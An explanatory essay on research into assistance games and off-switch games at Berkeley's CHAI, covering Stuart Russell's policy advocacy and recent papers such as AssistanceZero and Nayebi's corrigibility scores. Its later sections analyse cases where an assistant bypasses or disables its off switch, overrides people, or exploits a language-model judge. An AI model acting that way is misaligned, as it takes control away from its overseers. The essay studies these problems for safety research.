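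Only two of six graduates of the centre joined an AI company, though this is a small sample. The same report names four recent graduates. Dennis went to DeepMind and Gleave to FAR.AI, a safety organisation, while Paria Rashidinejad became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and Andrea Bajcsy a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Of the other two, Hadfield-Menell stayed in academia and Shah joined DeepMind. Shah has said he changed subject because of his own judgment about where his time was best spent. Dragan moved to Google DeepMind several years after the decline began.

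The lack of successors is better evidence than the departures that researchers abandoned the programme. CHAI kept admitting students, and several worked on related problems. Carroll studied models of human behaviour that help machines collaborate with people, and Freedman continued her work on learning from several teachers. Yet none of the graduate students' papers in the 2023 report extends the original games.

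Money and jobs may have mattered most to these newcomers. The founders of the theory already had reputations and could raise funds for almost anything they chose. A student looking for a thesis topic in 2022 could see 24 research groups with new grants for deep learning projects, but no comparable programme for assistance games. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to the Minecraft competition that Shah helped organise, but the competition was about learning from human feedback. None of the students has said publicly that money or jobs decided their choice of topic, though few people would say so even if it were true.

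## Did Stuart Russell's policy work displace the research?

Russell could influence what newcomers at CHAI worked on, but he was also becoming one of the world's best-known advocates of regulating AI. If his policy work took time away from assistance games, it should have grown sharply before CHAI's output on them fell around 2020, but most of the growth came later.

### The campaign before 2020

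Russell was campaigning against lethal autonomous weapons before CHAI existed. According to TIME, he became a vocal supporter of a ban after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013. The World Economic Forum describes a lecture he gave on the subject in Britain in 2014 and his long effort at the UN to secure a ban. He became co-chair of the Forum's council on AI and robotics in 2016 and joined its Global AI Council in 2018.

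His work on controlling AI dates from the same years. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a closing chapter on what would happen if the field succeeded. At the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off and expected researchers to find safeguards along the way. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he began to see a possible route to human-level AI and started working on how people could keep control of it.

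Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons and his research on assistance games address largely separate problems. The campaign opposes even autonomous weapons that obey their owners perfectly, and no assistance game would make those weapons safer for their targets. The campaign therefore competed with the research for Russell's time from the start, but CHAI's most productive years on the games fell in the middle of the campaign. A steady demand on his time cannot by itself explain a drop in 2020.

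An increase in the demands on Russell's time could explain the narrowing. *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, and promoting a popular book takes time. On one day in February 2020, Russell spoke at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence and then gave an interview to the Carnegie Council (2020), an organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs. If promoting the book took months away from supervising students, the timing would roughly fit the narrowing after 2020. How he divided his hours that year is unknown.

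Russell's Reith Lectures, part of an annual BBC series, came too late to have started the decline. CHAI's output on the games had already been low for more than a year when Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* discussed the lectures in December 2021.

### The surge after ChatGPT

In March 2023 Russell and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He explained that governments move slowly and that a six-month pause on more powerful models would let regulation "catch up" (quoted in Sharma, 2025). That July he testified in the US Senate about AI oversight.

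In CHAI's progress report for May 2022 to April 2023, Russell and his staff wrote that he had given "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" that year. If there were 200 and each took half a day, they would have taken 100 working days, or about two-fifths of a working year. The real total could be much higher or lower, since some were short interviews and others required a flight to another continent.

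The report includes a selection of 37 media items. Only five date from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and 23 date from the two months beginning on 30 March 2023, just after the pause letter. The list of Russell's contacts with policymakers follows a similar pattern, with about 30 dated entries, all from 2023. They include a meeting at 10 Downing Street, another with Singapore's communications minister, and one with the staff of Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader. Seven concern autonomous weapons. The list omits a lecture he gave in October 2022 at the invitation of the Speaker of the House of Lords, but a few omissions would not account for such a steep rise.

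Russell and his staff welcomed the change. They called ChatGPT's release an important opportunity for CHAI to pay more attention to emerging regulation, which it had discussed for years as a hypothetical. They also claimed that Russell's involvement had been "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. They offered no supporting evidence from European officials, and CHAI had an incentive to impress its donors. Russell later seemed less satisfied with the law. He told Handelsblatt that when officials were drafting it, people had no clear sense of what effective regulation was. In his view, rules are effective only if following them necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

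Other people at CHAI worked on policy too. The centre hired a policy fellow in May 2022, and Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist there, co-wrote a brief on social media algorithms for the US Supreme Court. But policy remained only one part of the centre's work. AI governance was one of eight subject areas at its June 2023 workshop, which also included language model alignment and human cognition.

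By late 2025 Russell was also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports that the association planned its second annual meeting for February 2026, so it had probably held its first by early 2025. In February 2026 Russell also went to an AI summit in New Delhi. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, quotes him as saying he went because it helps if each government understands the issue.

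### Who did the research?

Russell did not need to work on the early papers every day. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and a senior supervisor is often listed last. Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, was the first author of the papers on CIRL and the off switch. Milli was the first author of the paper on obedience, and Chan of the paper on assistive bandits.

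Author order doesn't show who had the ideas. A supervisor also helps decide which students join and which problems they hear about, so a few missed meetings could affect the research more than the loss of a few hours' work would. But CHAI had nine faculty investigators in 2020, and the other eight could have supervised papers on the games while Russell was travelling.

Russell also kept publishing. The 2023 report lists ten technical papers under his name, all with someone else as first author, on subjects such as beating Go programs and coordination among agents. Of the journal articles and conference papers the report lists, the only one he wrote alone is the *Nature* article on AI weapons.

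These papers make it hard to argue that advocacy left Russell no time for research. He may have contributed little to some of them, and several probably began before his busiest months. Even so, he co-authored ten technical papers in a year of intense policy work. Lack of time could have reduced that number, but it doesn't explain why none of the papers was about the games.

### Proof before release

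Russell's main policy demand is that developers show a system is safe before they release it. This demand comes from his criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a goal and the machine works out how to achieve it. He told ERR that he had missed the problem with this model when he wrote the first edition of his textbook. He usually illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then lost his food, drink and family.

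In a podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell credited the safety benefits of his own design to the machine's uncertainty about its objective. The off-switch theorem lets a designer work out, before running such a machine, when it will defer. There is no such result for a trained language model. In May 2023 Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody could tell whether these models were safe because nobody truly understood how they worked. In CHAI's report that month, he and his staff wrote that it must be possible to prove that a system will work in both expected and unexpected situations, and that seeming to work is not enough.

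Russell's standard would be hard to meet through testing alone. He told Whitworth that an acceptable chance of human extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Even for a much milder fault that engineers could safely test for, they would need about 300 million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one run in 100 million, and those runs would have to resemble real use. A mathematical guarantee could cover untested situations, provided its assumptions hold.

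It is also hard to say what developers should prove. Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. A general-purpose AI system can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposes "behavioural red lines", specific things no system may ever do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. This requirement is much narrower than the provably beneficial AI he wanted in 2017, because a system could stay within these lines and still misunderstand what its user wants.

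The demand does not require developers to build assistance games, and an assistance game would not automatically meet it. An inspector would also have to check the proof's assumptions, because of errors like those Carey described.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for the industry to pace its progress. Russell told NDTV that merely slowing down was like heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted developers to be barred from going further until they had demonstrated that their system had the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines already must. He thought this was what Amodei was really asking for.

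Whether a slower pace would be enough depends on how long safety research takes. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that Russell described a point at which the time left before people lose control of AI becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to believe that point has already passed. Suppose that loss of control is six years away at the present pace and a solution is ten years away. Slowing AI development by a third would stretch the six years to nine, still one year short. If the solution needed only eight years, slowing down would be enough.

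A barrier doesn't require anyone to guess these numbers correctly, but every country with advanced AI has to enforce it. Russell therefore wants the United States, China and others to agree on minimum standards. He cites the international ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as a precedent.

In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports Russell's claim that the White House had begun talking to AI companies about a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which approves medicines before they go on sale. Gilman also reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because it could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions within weeks. Russell's rule would have required that examination before the release.

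In October 2026 Russell told The Information that perfect alignment with human goals is unattainable. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he regrets using the term "alignment" in 2014, because people now think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run, and called for compulsory government certification.

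This view is consistent with assistance games, because a machine that can never finish learning what people want may always have something to gain by consulting them. But the view fits less well with the hope in the original CIRL paper that machines would provably arrive at the right purpose.

### Lost time, poor uptake or parallel work?

Advocacy may have taken time from Russell's research, he may have turned to advocacy because developers did not take up his ideas, or he may have done both kinds of work side by side. In these interviews he explains why he took up the control problem, signed the pause letter and went to Delhi. He doesn't say that policy work took time from his research, or that he turned to it because developers ignored his theory. His motives therefore have to be inferred from dates and passing remarks.

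Policy work plausibly took time from Russell's research in 2023, but CHAI's output on the games had fallen well before then. Lost time may have had a small effect in 2019 and 2020, when Russell was promoting his book.

Russell's remarks give more support to the idea that poor uptake of the research encouraged his advocacy. He told Whitworth that he had been working on AI systems that are "happy to be turned off". He believes that AI can be both superintelligent and safe, but said that the path there is difficult and "it's not the path we're following". Gardels quotes him as saying that people inside the companies admit they are hardly working on the control problem, because they have to release the next version before their competitors do. A legal requirement to prove that a system is safe before selling it would give companies a reason to pay for research on designs that make such proof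 possible.

Developers' poor uptake of assistance games cannot explain why Russell began his advocacy, though, because he was campaigning against autonomous weapons before the theory existed. It was also not his only reason for doing more in 2023. He told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe, and that the pause letter and other scientists' warnings had made governments receptive.

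At least until 2022, the dates suggest that Russell's policy work ran alongside his research rather than displacing it. He took up both between 2012 and 2014 and pursued both during CHAI's best years for research on the games. After ChatGPT's release, he increasingly used the theory to argue for regulation, while his technical papers dealt mostly with other subjects. Some of his advocacy concerned problems that the theory could not solve. As CNN noted, rebuilding AI on a different foundation would not stop people from misusing it, so Russell would have had reason to campaign even if every developer had adopted assistance games.

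## Do later results show that the obstacles can be overcome?

Russell returned to technical work on assistance games in 2025 and 2026. He co-authored papers on a method for playing a much larger assistance game than anyone had solved before, how quickly two players can learn to play one, and a new version of the off-switch game. The method is the most relevant to why the research narrowed. If researchers had stayed away because solving the games took too much computation, a way around that difficulty should have brought some of them back.

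### Building houses in Minecraft

Cassidy Laidlaw and seven Berkeley colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, describe the method in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while the games earlier researchers had solved had fewer than 20.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players can walk around, place blocks and break them, which gives each more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Both gain 1 point for a correct action and lose 1 for an incorrect one. They cannot send messages, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the human builds.

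The team first tried PPO, an algorithm often used in RLHF, but the assistant it trained built almost nothing. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so doing nothing scored better. The shared score also rose and fell with the human's actions, which made it hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped. When the team rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added some encouragement to place the right ones, it built 7% of the house. But the team warned that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

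AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules. The assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or how much reward an action will earn, so a neural network has to predict both. The network has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks;
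- how much more reward the pair is likely to earn;
- how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house;
- how likely the human is to take each possible action next.

The search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward from the predicted house. It then continues from the new position. After many such simulations, the assistant usually takes an action that the search tried often. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the house and the human's actions more accurately. The designers know the plan of every practice house, so they can correct the predictions.

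The network's belief consists of 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types in each of 1,100 cells, so it doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward because the total score is the sum of the scores for individual blocks. If a brick has an 80% chance of being right in a certain cell, placing it is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 points on average. At 40%, placing it is worth −0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait.

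The list of probabilities leaves out how the material in one cell depends on the material in others. If the walls are equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the list shows 50% for each material in every wall cell. The network can make up for this by changing all these predictions once the human places the first brick.

In the first tests, which used houses new to the assistant, a simulated human working alone completed 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero, the human and assistant together completed 80%, with the human placing or breaking only 158 blocks and the assistant building 27% of the house. A version without memory of earlier steps did not help, as one would expect when evidence about the plan arrives gradually.

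The assistant did just as well when the team turned off the search after training and took actions directly from the network. So the explicit belief about the house was essential for training, but the finished policy doesn't have to use it. The same network produces both the predicted house and the actions, probably from much the same information, but an engineer who reads the prediction cannot assume that the policy acts on it.

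### Which model of the human?

Training the assistant requires a simulated human for it to practise with. The team developed eight models of a human and compared them with recordings of five people building houses. In half of the 18 sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The table shows four of the eight models. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people working alone did next.

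| Simulated human | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward with some randomness (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copies the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copies the recorded people but also plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model, which approximates the early theory's usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's behaviour least accurately. The model that only copied people predicted individual actions most accurately, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding some planning brought its speed close to that of real people. Assistants trained with the models that copy and plan were the most useful to the other simulated humans, while those trained with the two pure reward-maximisers were the least useful.

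Misspecification was therefore a practical problem even in a building game, and the team used data to reduce it. This makes assistance games more like RLHF, since both now depend on records of what people do. The team needed only 18 sessions, but all the participants were doing the same well-defined task.

### Tests against other assistants and with people

The team compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembled the way companies train language models. One trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the human's actions, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The other began as a copy of the first and then learned to imitate the expert assistant in the recordings. The simulated human in this test was the one that both imitates people and plans ahead.

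| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, which could practise repeatedly and received an exact score each time, while the copying assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The experiment also included no full RLHF assistant, so it did not compare assistance games with the method they are meant to replace. The paper gives a fair reason for this, which is that people would find it hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left instead of a step up.

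Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had misplaced several blocks and the participant broke one or two, it broke the rest.

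This result undermines the claim that assistance games are too hard to compute for anything but toy problems. It provides much less evidence about safety, because the game has no off switch and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never met a person whose goal lay outside its prior. An assistant with a wrong prior could still become confident and override people, as Carey and Milli had found.

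### From houses to language

Language tasks differ from Minecraft much more than the number of possible goals suggests. Even a 50-word reply from a 50,000-word vocabulary has about 10²³⁵ possible forms, so a search could consider only a tiny fraction of them. There is also no target plan for scoring a reply to "help me plan my father's funeral" piece by piece, the way a Minecraft building can be scored block by block.

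*AssistanceZero* ends by sketching how to proceed. Each message in a conversation would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written task description from a large collection. One language model would see the description and play the user, and the assistant would have to work out the goal by talking to it. Another model, also given the description, would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

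Unlike the version of GPT-3 that learned to ask by copying examples, such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions if the task was too complicated for the user to explain in a message or two. The team also expected the assistant to deceive less, since fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge.

The main weakness of this plan is that a language model judges the answers. In Minecraft the computer scores every block correctly, but the model can overlook a missing requirement or rate an answer too highly because it sounds thorough. Training would then favour answers that exploit those mistakes, as it does with an RLHF reward model. The written descriptions may also leave out things that real users care about.

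The team's other suggestion, a programming assistant, avoids some of these problems. The hidden goal would be a set of tests for the finished program, some of them unknown even to the user. The assistant would gain by looking for bugs the user hadn't noticed. Companies already train models to write programs that pass tests, so much of the training setup exists. An assistance game would add a simulated user who knows more about the task than she has said.

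### How well can two players learn?

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and four Berkeley colleagues including Russell, provides guarantees for a simpler game that lasts T rounds. The human has a wish that may change from round to round. In each round she takes an action, and the assistant, which sees her action but not her wish, responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

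The assistant has to learn what the user's actions mean. Suppose the user can press one of three buttons. She has to decide which button to press for each thing she might want, and the assistant has to decide how to respond to each button. They cannot agree on these choices in advance, and each press may also have effects of its own.

The authors measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen in hindsight:

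assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward the players earned)

The players' regret is the gap between what they earn and a fraction α of what the best pair would have earned. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds the best pair would have earned 8,000 and the players earn 5,000. With α = 1, their regret is 3,000. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, the target is 5,057 and their regret is 57.

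Ananthakrishnan and her colleagues give learning algorithms for both players whose regret over T rounds, with α = 1 − 1/e, grows roughly as T^(3/4). In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of the best possible reward. The regret per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which certain sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies, regret grows only as the square root of T, and halving the regret per round takes about four times as many rounds.

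The first difficulty is the number of policies. With 20 possible wishes and ten actions for each player, there are 10³⁰ pairs of policies. The paper uses the fact that a new response adds less when the assistant already offers many, because it mostly serves wishes that another response also serves. Efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. The second difficulty is that each player is learning while the other changes. To solve this, the paper has the human change her policy rarely and the assistant adapt quickly when she does.

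### Why 63% is a barrier

The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction starts from a well-known problem called maximum coverage, which is to choose *k* sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. For example, a city that can afford three fire stations may want as many homes as possible to be near one.

One method is to take the set that covers the most items, then repeatedly add the set that covers the most new items. When choosing *k* sets, each choice closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best solution, so at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left at the end. This guarantees 75% of the best coverage for two sets, 65% for ten, and close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for very many. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing any fraction larger than 1 − 1/e in general is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing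 it would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

The authors turn any such puzzle into an assistance game:

1. Each item becomes a possible wish, and all wishes are equally likely.
2. Each set becomes a possible response by the assistant, which earns 1 if the set contains the human's wish and 0 otherwise.
3. The human gets *k* buttons, which do nothing except send a signal.
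4. The assistant can attach one response to each button, so it can use at most *k* responses. The human presses a button whose response satisfies her wish, if there is one.

The pair's average reward is then the share of items that the chosen sets cover. A better pair of policies would give a better solution to the puzzle, so finding such a pair is at least as hard as finding that solution. A learning algorithm with low regret for a larger α would produce such a pair after a manageable number of rounds, so it would also solve the puzzle, at least with the help of random choices.

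So assistance can be hard even when both players want the same thing and the human never makes a mistake. But this result is about the worst case, and real tasks may have a structure that makes them easier, as building houses in Minecraft does.

The positive results depend on strong assumptions. The assistant sees the reward after each round, which it never does in the original game. In practice, the user would have to report how good each result was, which is close to the human feedback in RLHF. The human also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and few people would. The guarantee also assumes that her wishes do not depend on what happened earlier, although someone who has just received a coffee is less likely to want another. The paper shows that if an opponent could choose the wishes in response to the players, regret might grow in proportion to T, so the players' average shortfall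 per round would not shrink to zero.

### When the machine knows something the human does not

The original off-switch theorem assumes that the human has all the relevant information that the machine has. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption because people worry most about whether they can switch off machines that have more information than they do. In the partially observable off-switch game, the human and the machine still share the same goal, but each sees only part of the situation. The machine then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision.

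In one example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is either legacy or modern, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
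| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the woman's decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code then earns 3 or −1, and modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where she stops it. Garber and colleagues show that the average, 7/4, is the best possible without messages. Under this plan the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the woman is perfectly rational and the assistant is trying to help her.

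Giving the human more information does not always fix this, because it can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant waits with both types of code when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best plan has the assistant run one type without asking. She then knows that whenever it waits, the code is of the other type, and the full version number lets her use that knowledge. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

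Letting the assistant send messages also has mixed effects. Suppose the assistant in the first example can tell the woman whether its code is legacy or modern. She then has the information to make every decision herself, with the assistant always deferring, for an average payoff of 2. But she could get the same payoff by telling the assistant her version number and letting it make every decision without deferring, so the payoff alone gives no reason to prefer the safer plan. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine that can report everything it has seen can always defer without lowering the average payoff. If it can send only a limited number of different messages, increasing that number can make it defer less.

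Garber and colleagues argue that behaviour can be worrying even when it gives the woman the highest payoff, because the payoff in such a model may not capture all her preferences. A designer may therefore accept a lower payoff to keep the machine under control. The paper leaves open how often cases like these arise in real life. Its game also has only one round and assumes that the human is rational and that human feedback is free.

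This result makes the theory harder to apply to advanced systems. A coding agent may read thousands of files before it asks for permission, and no user could read a full report of what it saw. Uncertainty about what the user wants would then not be enough to make the agent wait.

### Deference with and without uncertainty

Benavoli and colleagues reached a more encouraging result about computation. In their version of the off-switch game, the human first tells the robot some of her preferences. They simulated 1,000 people who each gave a robot 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of each person's utility never deferred. Three robots that kept a posterior, computed with different degrees of accuracy, deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions, so a rough posterior worked about as well as a good one. However, the theory behind the test assumes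 that the robot starts with the right prior.

They also considered messages that burden the human, such as by taking up her time. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because asking burdens her and tells it nothing new. An uncertain robot defers only if what it expects to learn outweighs the burden. They equate not deferring with disabling the off switch, which is a strong reading, because a robot that acts without asking may still stop when someone presses the button.

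Another approach is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a machine with five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi weights the scores so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on a higher score. Suppose deferring has a weight of 10 and scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, while the task has a weight of 1 and scores between −1 and 1. Acting alone then loses 20 points on deferring and gains at most 2 on the task. Nayebi sets the other weights so that the remaining scores cannot make up the difference either.

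Such a machine waits even when it is certain that its action is good, so fully updated deference is no longer a problem. It also waits in every version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. In the file example, always waiting would reduce the average payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the machine could not send messages. But Nayebi's machine can send them, so it could truthfully tell the woman which code it has written, and the payoff could reach 2.

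The guarantee for a single decision is fairly robust, because small errors in learning the scores lead to a proportionally small chance of failure. The guarantee for repeated decisions is much weaker, because it requires the penalty for misbehaving in one round to exceed anything the machine could gain later. With the weights in Nayebi's order, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. Few useful assistants could discount the future so heavily. Even at a discount factor of 0.1, the limit on the chance of failure is more than a billion times as sensitive to errors over ten rounds as over one.

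Nayebi suggests ways to compute the five scores for a language model, such as using the probability that it will produce a stop signal, but the main text reports no experiments. The design still uses the off-switch game as a test, but it drops the idea behind the original theorem, that a machine should defer because it has something to learn.

### Is this a revival?

Assistance games are better regarded by machine learning researchers than they were a few years ago. ICML, which rejected Chan's paper on assistive bandits in 2018, published *AssistanceZero* in 2025 and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* in 2026. AAAI, another leading conference, published Garber and colleagues' work.

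Much of this work still comes from Berkeley. Russell co-authored all three papers, and Dragan co-authored one. But the lead authors had no part in the 2016 and 2017 papers, so the founders have some successors. Mark Bedaywi worked on both the regret paper and the new off-switch game. Michael Jordan and Nika Haghtalab, who joined Russell on the regret paper, are established machine learning theorists, and their interest suggests that the mathematics is still worth studying.

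Researchers elsewhere have mostly worked on the off-switch game. They include Nayebi at Carnegie Mellon, the group in Dublin and Lugano, and Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop at the Alan Turing Institute in London. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to several machines and lets two robots ask the same human for supervision. If the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them may ask for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational, which is surprising given the original game.

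The new papers are a small revival of the theory, with one substantial experiment. They cite one another but share few methods. The regret paper, for instance, mentions AssistanceZero as an algorithm that performs well but takes an entirely different approach. Each group seems to have returned to the subject for its own reasons, so there is little sign yet that solving the computational problem in Minecraft has brought other researchers to it.

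The revival also did not depend on new sources of money. Open Philanthropy's funding of CHAI supported both AssistanceZero and the new off-switch game. The regret paper lists the same donor, under its new name, alongside American government agencies, Google and the European Union.

A well-equipped team could probably have attempted something similar to AssistanceZero around 2020, when the work at CHAI was falling off, because most of what it used already existed. AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and the collection of Minecraft houses in 2019. The technique for the best simulated human came in 2022, but the first successful tests used a simpler one that only copied people, which researchers had long known how to build. An earlier attempt might have failed, since the solution looks easier in hindsight. But the games were apparently not quite as intractable as researchers thought, and part of the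 obstacle was that few people tried.
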